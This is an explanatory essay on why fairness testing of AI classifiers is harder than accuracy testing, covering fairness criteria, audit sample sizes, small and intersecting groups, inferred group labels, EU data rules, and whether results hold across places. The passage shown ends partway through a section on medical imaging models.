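# Why testing AI systems for fairness is harder than testing them for accuracy

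## What accuracy tests and fairness tests measure

An accuracy test measures how often an AI system gives the right answer. A fairness test measures whether the system treats groups of people, or comparable individuals, differently, and testers often hope to learn where any difference comes from. Both tests matter most when a prediction is used to decide something about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them or an employer interviews them. Lawmakers have begun to require fairness tests. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports that New York City's Local Law 144 mandates independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions, and that the European Union's AI Act imposes strict testing on high-risk systems.

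### Training, testing and scoring a classifier

Most of the systems in question are classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a few categories. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, called labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions match most of those labels. A model can match its training cases by learning patterns that hold only in those cases, so developers keep some labelled cases, the test set, out of training and score the finished model on those alone. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes the test error, the error rate on the test set, from the generalisation error, the error rate to expect over all valid data. Developers can measure the test error exactly, but it is only an estimate of the generalisation error.

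Suppose a bank trains a classifier to predict who will repay a loan and approves the applicants it marks as likely to repay. The bank tests the classifier on 1,000 held-out cases, and a confusion table sorts them by actual and predicted outcome. The numbers are invented.

| | Model approves | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 622 | 28 | 650 |
| Would default | 22 | 328 | 350 |

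The model is right in 622 + 328 = 950 cases, so its accuracy is 95%. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model marks as positive, here 622 of 650, or about 96%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it wrongly marks as positive, here 22 of 350, or about 6%. Accuracy can mislead even when fairness is not a concern. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic in the coming year. It is almost always right, but it is useless for assessing risk.

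A real bank would have trouble filling in the "refuses" column, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, treats this as the problem of selective labels. The missing outcomes distort measured accuracy as well as measured fairness.

### Protected attributes, proxies and gaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which unequal treatment is a concern. Deleting it from a model's inputs does not delete the information, because other inputs may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about the attribute without naming it. The office retailer Staples once offered online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. Its pricing rule did not use income, but *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) recounts how lower-income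 customers paid more because they generally lived farther from those shops. Many weak proxies together can be as informative as a strong one, so a model with hundreds of inputs can usually reconstruct an attribute that its developers removed.

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in some chosen rate. Suppose 900 of the bank's test cases come from group A and 100 from group B, and the model gets 36 wrong in group A and 14 in group B. With 50 errors in total, accuracy is still 95%, but the error rate is 4% in group A and 14% in group B. The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%), so it mostly reflects the larger group's error rate. Accuracy would be 95% even if all 50 errors fell on group B, leaving the model wrong on half of that group's cases and none of group A's.

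Tramèr and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model they built from real healthcare claims to predict how often a person would visit hospital. Its overall accuracy was high, but its errors fell disproportionately on elderly people, especially those with certain existing conditions. An insurer that used such a model to set premiums might unintentionally discriminate against those patients.

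The error rate is only one of the rates a tester could compare. Splitting the bank's confusion table by group, again with invented numbers, gives four different gaps from one set of predictions:

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 36 of 900 (4%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 10 points |
| Share approved | 600 of 900 (67%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 23 points |
| True positive rate | 582 of 600 (97%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 17 points |
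| False positive rate | 18 of 300 (6%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2 points |

Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates, and this model's rates differ by 23 percentage points. Someone concerned about creditworthy people being turned away would instead compare true positive rates, the share of good borrowers in each group who are approved. The bank refuses 20% of good borrowers from group B and 3% from group A. The two groups' false positive rates are nearly equal.

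Individual fairness requires that people alike in relevant respects get the same prediction, whatever the group rates are. A system can meet a group criterion and still fail this one. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives the example of an imaginary lender that approves a random 30% of "purple" applicants and the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are identical, so the lender satisfies demographic parity, but it applies different rules to the two groups. A tester would catch this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in colour and comparing the decisions.

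### What a fairness test needs in addition

The bank needed predictions and outcomes to test accuracy. It also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can run any of the group comparisons, and often it does not. *Beyond Internal Data* describes a bank whose loan model uses only inputs such as occupation and savings. The bank must obtain ethnicity data that the model never required in order to check for ethnic discrimination. An outside auditor may have even less to work with, seeing the model's predictions but no applicant data.

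A fairness test also needs enough cases in every group. One more error would raise group A's error rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, but group B's by a full percentage point. The true positive rate for group B is calculated from only 50 people.

Then someone has to choose a criterion. The choice matters because the bank's model looks nearly even on one rate and badly skewed on another, and some criteria cannot be met at the same time. Finally, someone has to set a tolerance, because two groups will almost never have exactly equal rates. *Classification* gives two common forms. A tester can allow the rates to differ by a fixed amount, or require the lower rate to be at least some fraction of the higher one. Some writers connect a fraction of four-fifths with the "80 percent rule" in discussions of US discrimination law. The bank's approval rates have a ratio of 0.66, so they would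 fail the four-fifths test.

No general theory determines how large a disparity must be to count as a fairness violation. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes these thresholds as highly dependent on context, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with hypothesis tests that account for the size of each subgroup. An accuracy test also needs a pass mark, but a buyer can often set it by considering the consequences of errors, whereas deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate is partly a moral and legal question.

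### Detecting a gap, predicting it and explaining it

Suppose the bank settles these questions and finds a 10-point gap in error rates on its 1,000 test cases. That result doesn't establish whether the gap will persist among next year's applicants or in another city, since those people were not in the test set, and it doesn't establish what caused the gap. Detecting a gap, predicting whether it will persist, and explaining its cause require different evidence, but reports of "bias" in a system often don't distinguish between them.

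Test results can fail to predict how a system will perform after release because the population changes (distribution shift). Zhang and colleagues cite unrepresentative test data as one reason to keep testing a system after release. It can also be hard to explain a gap between groups, because different faults can produce the same test results. Group B might have supplied too few training cases, the recorded outcomes for its members might be systematically wrong (label bias), or the type of model might be unable to fit the pattern in group B (model misfit). These faults need different remedies, and collecting more data from group B would not correct biased labels.

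*Testing discrimination in practice* describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues examined several other classifiers in the laboratory and argued that these had come to rely on makeup as a sign of sex. They attributed this to the many photographs of celebrities in training datasets, in which the women wear more prominent makeup than most women do. They argued that a shortage of dark-skinned people in the training photographs was not the reason for the errors. Their explanation may not apply to the commercial programs, which they did not examine, but the original finding of a gap does not depend on it.

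### Unfairness as a kind of bug

*Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reports that psychometricians began studying the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, and that researchers in machine learning and software engineering took up the subject from about 2008, as organisations came to rely on software in decisions about people.

The use of the word "bug" for bias in software came partly from companies. When users found in 2015 that Google's photo application had labelled black people as gorillas, its developers called the fault a bug and promised to fix it. Tramèr and colleagues took the description literally, arguing that such biases are "new kinds of bugs" and that programmers should look for them as rigorously as they look for security flaws. They built a tool, FairTest, for the purpose. Two years later, Galhotra and colleagues released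 Themis, a program that generates discrimination tests automatically. In *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) called on other software engineers to take up the problem, observing that few of them had attended that year's main conference on fairness in computing. FairWare (2018), an international workshop on software fairness, met the same year. By Chen and colleagues' count, 89% of publications on fairness testing have appeared since 2019.

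*Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) explains that testing in software engineering means running a system to reveal defects, while in machine learning it means evaluating a trained model's performance on held-out data. A model with 99% accuracy may count as a success by the machine-learning standard, but it still fails about once in every hundred runs. In line with the software engineering view, Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as an imperfection that makes a system violate its required fairness condition, so a bug can exist only once someone has stated that condition.

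Calling unfairness a bug also leads people to expect that someone will find the faulty part. Brun and Meliou place possible root causes in a system's requirements, algorithms, implementation or data. Their example of a data fault is E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. The service rejected naturalised citizens at 30 times the rate of citizens by birth, and the cause could be traced to one of its databases, the Department of Homeland Security's, where errors were more common. FairTest helps developers look for confounding factors that might explain a gap, but it does not cover other causes, such as too little training data.

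### The argument that fairness is harder, and the objection

A good result on one test set does not show that a system works in general, so a gap between groups that is small among one bank's applicants may be large elsewhere. When predictions are opaque, testers cannot see how robust a system is or why it makes mistakes. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) gives the example of biases that cancel each other out, which a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may miss. It is also hard to tell through software testing whether bias lies in the data or in the prediction algorithm, so a tester who finds a gap may not know what to fix.

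These difficulties apply to accuracy tests as well as fairness tests. Felderer and Ramler list opaque models among the obstacles to testing AI systems for any property. Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy, too, as a joint effect of data, program and software framework, with errors that grow or shrink as they pass through the system until nobody can tell where the fault lies. The argument must therefore show that each difficulty affects fairness tests more than accuracy tests.

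Fairness may be harder to test than accuracy because judging a fairness gap often requires knowing its cause, whereas a buyer may accept a 95% accurate model without knowing why it errs. Tramèr and colleagues cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The overall figures seemed to disfavour women, but individual departments showed no bias or a bias in favour of women. The difference was explained by which departments people applied to.

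Much teaching material takes a simpler view, treating a group fairness test as only an accuracy test run once per group. The University at Buffalo's *Fairness and Algorithms* introduces true and false positive rates as "different notions of accuracy" that have nothing to do with fairness as such. *fairness i*, a set of slides for a software engineering course, tells students to build a separate validation set for each group and measure the error rates on each. The essay *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* treats bias against an ethnic group and a shopping site's neglect of small sellers as two cases of poor performance on an important slice of the data. Bad labels do not show that fairness is harder to test either, since biased records distort conclusions about performance as well as fairness, as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out.

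The simple view correctly describes how to measure gaps in error rates, which many fairness tests report. The bank's 4% and 14% came from splitting one test set in two and counting the errors in each part, and the second part had a ninth as many cases. But the simple view does not cover demographic parity or individual fairness. In the bank's test set, 67% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, so a model that made no errors would score 100% in both groups and still miss demographic parity by 17 points. Individual fairness is in one respect easier to test than accuracy, because Galhotra and colleagues only check whether the answers to a pair of applications match, while an accuracy test requires knowing the right answers.

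## Statistical theory of how much test data a fairness comparison needs

The bank's test found an error rate of 4% in group A and 14% in group B. A different sample of 1,000 applicants from the same population would have given somewhat different rates. Before looking for a cause, a tester needs to know how much of the 10-point gap could be due to chance, which depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

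### The uncertainty of a difference between two rates

Score each case 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true error rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true one. Two groups contain different people, so chance errors in one rate are independent of chance errors in the other, and the variances add:

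variance of the gap = p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

For the bank, group A's term is 0.04 × 0.96/900, or about 0.00004, and group B's is 0.14 × 0.86/100, or about 0.00120. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 people in group B. The standard error of the gap is 3.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 3 to 17 points. For the overall error rate, the 95% interval from the same 1,000 cases is only 3.6% to 6.4%. Testing another 9,000 applicants from group A would barely narrow the interval for the gap.

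By the same formula, if both groups have the same true error rate and the smaller one makes up a share q of a random sample, estimating the gap between them takes 1/(q(1 − q)) times as many cases as estimating the overall rate equally precisely. That is 4 times as many when the groups are equal in size and about 15 times when the smaller group is 7% of the sample. Estimating an overall accuracy of 80% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 680 cases (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.03²). Estimating the gap equally precisely takes about 2,700 cases with equal groups and about 10,500 with a 7% minority.

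### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor may only want to know whether a gap exists, which takes less data than measuring it closely. The planning question is then one of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size when it exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for the total number of cases:

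n = (z_α + z_β)² × (σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q)) / (τ − t)²

- τ is the gap that the auditor presumes to exist, and t is the largest gap that the auditor would tolerate.
- q is the share of the sample that comes from group 1.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances that one sampled person contributes in each group. For demographic parity, this is r(1 − r), where r is the share of the group with favourable predictions.
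- z_α sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a risk of 5%.
- z_β sets the power. It is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

The total is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ. For rates that are not extreme, this means taking close to half the sample from each group, even if one group is rare in the population.

To illustrate the formula, Singh and colleagues trained a model on US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compared its performance for white and Black people. They assumed that the true gaps equaled those in their test data, set the tolerance at zero and divided the sample between the groups in the best proportion.

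| Rate compared | Presumed gap | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 (demographic parity) | 0.09 | 855 |
| True positive rate | 0.11 | 1,379 |
| True negative rate | 0.03 | 6,540 |
| Positive predictive value (share of positive predictions that are right) | 0.06 | 4,364 |
| Negative predictive value (share of negative predictions that are right) | 0.003 | 846,671 |

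Comparing true positive rates takes 1.6 times as many cases as testing demographic parity, even though the gap is larger, because only people who earn over $50,000 count towards the true positive rate. It also requires each person's actual income, whereas demographic parity requires only the predictions.

The test for negative predictive value needs 846,671 cases because the gap is only 0.003. Required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.09 would need about 940. Few auditors would want to detect a gap as small as 0.003, and under any sensible tolerance it would not count as a violation. A tolerance can also increase the number of cases needed. If the auditor for demographic parity accepted a gap of 5 points, the test would have to distinguish 9 points from 5 instead of from zero, which would take about 4,000 cases instead of 855.

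The figure of 855 also assumes that the auditor can choose whom to sample. Black people made up about 7% of the survey data. The model predicted a high income for 34.8% of them and 44.0% of white people, so the variances are 0.227 and 0.246. With q = 0.07, the formula gives about 3,200 cases for a simple random sample. That is nearly five times the 680 needed to estimate overall accuracy to within 3 points, and even a sample that large gives only an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap.

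An auditor has to supply the presumed gap and the variances before collecting the data. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and they advise treating the result as a rough approximation.

### Gaps that arise by chance

When test groups are small, their measured error rates can differ even if the model performs equally well for everyone. If a model has a true error rate of 20% in two groups of 50 people, the measured rates will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 10 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. Among ten such groups, chance alone will separate the best and worst by about 17 points on average, which a tester could mistake for unfairness. With 5,000 people in each group, that average gap would shrink to less than 2 points.

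Fairness toolkits often condense the results for many groups into one number, such as the difference between the best and worst group or the average distance from the mean. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of these summaries and found that all of them overestimate the true disparity. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal-sized groups, the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model that performed equally well for everyone would seem more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, and a developer who believed the number might give up accuracy to fix a disparity that did not exist.

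The expected variance of the measured rates across groups equals the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance within them. With 100 groups of 50 people and an accuracy of 80% in every group, the true variance is zero, but the expected measured variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance corrects for this excess.

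Putting an interval around the corrected figure is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the figure for each. This resampling adds chance variation to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues derived a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts both. They checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets. When all groups performed equally, the uncorrected and singly corrected intervals never contained it, while the double-corrected ones did more than 99% of the time. When accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, the uncorrected intervals contained it at most 15% of the time and the double-corrected ones at least 93%.

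The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers use heavily. The smallest of its eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected estimate showed clear variation in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. This doesn't show that the classifier was fair, because groups of 15 people are too small to rule out a serious gap. The estimator also measures only the overall spread, so it cannot identify which group is worse off.

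### Intersecting groups and many comparisons

A model may perform worse for women of colour than its separate results for women and for people of colour would suggest. Checking for this means dividing the test set further, and each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes, a three-way gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities into 2,592 groups. Testing 50 people from each group would take about 130,000 cases.

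Real test sets fall far short of these numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, examined 78 subgroups of patients. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, 54 subgroups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The study estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, more than any subgroup had. The formula from Singh and colleagues gives about 1,000 per group for rates near 20%, if every patient counts towards the rate. The median subgroup is well below that too.

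Some measures need even more data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that many measures of the distance between groups require exponentially many samples. It uses Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, a measure designed for intersecting groups, which needs fewer.

Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that unreliable results from tiny groups have little effect. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for the people whom fairness tests are often meant to protect. If the weighted gap can be as large as 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. The rule also discourages data collection, because the test becomes stricter for a group as its share of the data grows.

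Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require that a model perform well enough for every group, and they describe two ways to test this. An "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it is not. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 50 members. By their formulas, the optimist fails the model only if it is right for 29 or fewer members, and the pessimist passes it only if it is right for 40 or more. Any result from 30 to 39 passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With so few people, the verdict depends on which presumption the tester starts with, and statistics cannot settle which one to choose.

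Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% level, twenty independent tests of a perfectly even model have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, control these errors differently for two auditing tasks. An auditor who certifies that groups are safe wants almost no false certificates. For this task, they resample the test data many times, record the largest deviation across all groups each time (scaled for group size), and use those maxima to set margins that hold for every group at once. An auditor who flags groups for further investigation can tolerate a few mistakes, so for flagging they limit the expected share of flags that are false.

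One test applied the flagging method to records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a program that rates criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. The method was set to flag groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, was at least 5 percentage points above average. With false flags held to 10%, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which suggests that a disparity usually discussed in terms of race affects young defendants more generally.

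Protecting against false results reduces statistical power. In one of the simulations by Cherian and Candès, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that deserved a certificate when the test set had 100 cases, and 71% when it had 1,600. In a harder simulation, where many groups were close to the threshold, it certified only 6% even with 1,600 cases.

### A test that adapts to group size

A fixed threshold, such as a 10-point gap, treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace it with a procedure that takes account of how much data each group supplies. It tests mainly for demographic parity and works as follows:

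1. Count the favourable and unfavourable predictions in the group, and do the same for everyone outside it. This gives four counts.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test. Divide the measured gap by its standard error, and report a violation if the result is further than 1.96 from zero.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian test. Begin with a flat prior, which treats all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, and update it with the counts.
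4. Draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the gap for each. The middle 95% of those gaps form a credible interval, and the test reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

The Wald test relies on the measured gap following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small groups. If a group has two members and the model gives neither a favourable prediction, the measured rate is 0%, and p(1 − p)/n is zero as well. The formula then treats a rate based on two people as exact. The results for four groups in the Adult data show the effect, with gaps in percentage points relative to everyone outside the group:

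| Group | People | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With only two girls in the data, the Wald test would indicate discrimination with high confidence, while the Bayesian interval shows that the data are compatible with almost anything. With 1,522 people, the two methods give nearly the same result. Bootstrapping did not help with the smallest group because resampling two identical cases always produces the same two cases.

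Ferrara and colleagues compared their size-adaptive test with a 10-point threshold on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, using 20 random splits of each into training and test data. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in about half of the splits, whereas the test gave the same result every time. For one large Adult group, the test detected a gap that was unlikely to be due to chance but was too small to exceed the threshold. The test checks only whether a gap differs from zero, not whether it is large enough to matter. It also tests each group separately without correcting for the number of groups, so an auditor with hundreds of groups would still need something like the methods of Cherian and Candès.

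Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. When a model refuses 90% of all applicants, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can report that it is worse off. With 34 members, all of them would be refused by chance 2.8% of the time (0.9³⁴), just above the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction. Detection improves gradually as groups get larger. In simulations reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the test detected a true 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a small group "unresolved" when the test finds nothing, because a "pass" would suggest that the model had been shown to be fair.

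### Missing and inferred group labels

All these calculations assume that the tester knows each person's group. When ethnicity hasn't been recorded, US auditors often use a method called BISG, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each group.

Mistakes in those estimates can hide a gap. Suppose the bank infers group membership and gets it wrong for 10% of each group, independently of whether the model errs. The 180 people labelled as group B would then include 90 real members and 90 people from group A. Their error rate would be about 9%, against 4% for those labelled as group A, so the measured gap would be 5 points instead of 10. The distortion is greatest for small groups, because the misclassified people from a large group can equal or outnumber a small group's real members. A larger test set would make the estimate of the gap more precise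 but would not correct this distortion.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives formulas for the distortion that group probabilities introduce. An auditor can assume different levels of accuracy for the probabilities and see how the measured gap changes or, for some measures, calculate a limit on its error. According to the paper, BISG is quite accurate at the population level, but the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the quality of the probabilities. The auditor therefore needs some evidence about the missing group labels.

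Asking people directly avoids the problem, but in Europe the law restricts what a company may do with the answers. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of personal data, while age and sex are not. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, on the grounds that harmful biases can arise there too. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

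The permission is narrow. Under the current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must limit re-use of the data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. Barring other parties from access could make an outside auditor's work harder, and after deletion the organisation may have to collect the data again for a later test. The wider permission also explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. A European bank may now be allowed to ask applicants about their ethnicity for this purpose, but it still has to persuade enough of them to answer.

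### How far targeted sampling solves the problem

None of this mathematics is specific to fairness. Jerzy Neyman published the rule for dividing a sample between groups in the 1930s, for use in surveys, and William Cochran introduced the correction for variance between groups in 1954. Accuracy tests have the same difficulty with rare cases. A hospital measuring how often a model catches a disease that affects 7% of its patients must examine about 14 patients to find each one who has it. On this view, fairness audits need competent planning, and an auditor who lacks data on a small group should collect more from that group.

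This is mostly right for two large, known groups. Targeted sampling cuts the income audit from 3,200 cases to 855. The 855 would include about 420 Black respondents, compared with about 225 in the random sample. Other standard techniques can get more information from the same data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that combines cases with and without known outcomes, which helps when outcomes are expensive to collect.

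But targeting requires knowing who belongs to the group before choosing the sample. Without that information, an auditor would have to ask roughly 6,000 people about their group membership to find 420 from a group that makes up 7% of the population, though the auditor would not need to establish the incomes of the others. A sample divided in the best way for comparing Black and white people may also contain too few older women or disabled applicants, so each new comparison may need its own sample.

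Some groups are too small to provide enough test data. A hospital that has treated 30 uninsured Black patients cannot test its model on 1,000 of them. It could pool data with other hospitals, but their patients might differ from its own. It could also merge the group with a larger one, but then it could not measure the model's performance on the original group separately. The model may also have had few examples from the group to learn from, so the group for which a performance gap is hardest to detect may also be one where a gap is likely.

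When a group is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends relying instead on evidence about how the decision procedure works, which inputs it uses, how a protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what the organisation is known to do in practice. Accuracy tests rarely need such evidence, because developers can use any additional case from the population to improve their estimate of overall accuracy.

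## Repeat experiments: whether results from one test set hold elsewhere

Sampling theory supports conclusions only about people like those in the test set. To find out whether a result holds more widely, researchers repeat the test with something changed, such as the test set, the place, the training run or the task.

### What a held-out score guarantees

A score on held-out test cases estimates how well a model will do on new cases drawn the same way, as long as nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model. The score may not hold for cases from another source or for another model trained by the same procedure.

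Using a model in a new place can affect its accuracy and its fairness gaps differently. Suppose the bank uses its model in two other cities, where group B again makes up 10% of applicants. The error rates are invented.

| | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home city | 4% | 14% | 95% | 10 points |
| Second city | 3% | 23% | 95% | 20 points |
| Third city | 10% | 20% | 89% | 10 points |

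In the second city, the model does slightly better for group A and much worse for group B, so the gap doubles while accuracy doesn't change. In the third, errors rise equally in both groups, so accuracy falls but the gap stays the same. When the mix of groups is constant, the change in the overall error rate is a weighted average of the changes in the two groups' error rates, while the change in the gap is the difference between those two changes. This arithmetic doesn't make either accuracy or the gap more stable than the other, so finding out whether one is requires experiments.

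### A new test set for the same task

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paying online workers to check them against the original instructions. Then they ran a range of old and recent classifiers on both sets. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

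The order of the models hardly changed, however. The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but across all the models, old accuracy predicted new accuracy almost perfectly. The most recent models also lost slightly less accuracy than the others. This counts against an obvious explanation for the drop, that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, because the most recent models should then have lost the most.

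Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. To check, they built three versions of the new test set that differed in how consistently the workers had recognised the images. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original score to 2.1 points above it, even though they had removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

The old test would have helped a buyer choose the best model, but a buyer who relied on the 83% figure would have been disappointed. A fairness gap is also a comparison, so it might hold on a new test too, if harder cases raise both groups' error rates together. The ImageNet experiment does not show whether this happens, because it did not compare groups of people.

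### New places

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, assembled new datasets from US census surveys to replace the ageing Adult dataset. One task, with about 1.66 million records from 2018, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model on one state, tested it on the other 49, and recorded its accuracy and its demographic parity gap by race. Both varied substantially from state to state, and either could get better or worse. When they adjusted the predictions to achieve demographic parity in the home state, the model could still fail to achieve it in other states.

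*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests models trained on California data in 11 other states and compares training methods by their "deployment gap", a measure of how much fairness changes in the new state. The paper's own method, STABLE, had by far the smallest gap, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than most rivals'. Whether a fairness result holds elsewhere therefore depends partly on how developers train the model, as well as on how different the places are.

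Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which different results carry over from one place to another:

- The chance of an error for a person with given inputs stays the same if people with the same inputs have the same probability of each outcome in both places.
- A demographic parity gap stays the same if, within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both places.
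- A gap in true or false positive rates stays the same if, within each group, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both places.

Because the results depend on different conditions, one result can hold in a new place while another changes. Even when the first condition is met, overall accuracy can change, since the new place may have more people who are hard to classify.

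In their first experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service to identify skin conditions from photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three. On US test cases, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, small enough that a tester could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. Statistical tests showed that the two datasets differed in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the images themselves.

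Their second experiment used data from a single hospital system in Boston. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on patients in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, so its size alone would not show that the age groups at a disadvantage had changed. For example, the model did worse for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and better for them in the cardiac units.

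Schrouff and colleagues then tried to close the age gap by adjusting the predictions so that true and false positive rates were equal across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but left a gap of 11.4 points in the cardiac units. An auditor with data only from the general units would have preferred the adjusted model, even though its accuracy gap in the cardiac units was larger than the original model's.

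### Whether the fairest model at home is the fairest elsewhere

Testing one model in one new place gives only one result. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnostic task, the training method and its settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other datasets, collected in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They checked whether the models that did best on the Boston test set also did best elsewhere, for each of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and protected attribute.

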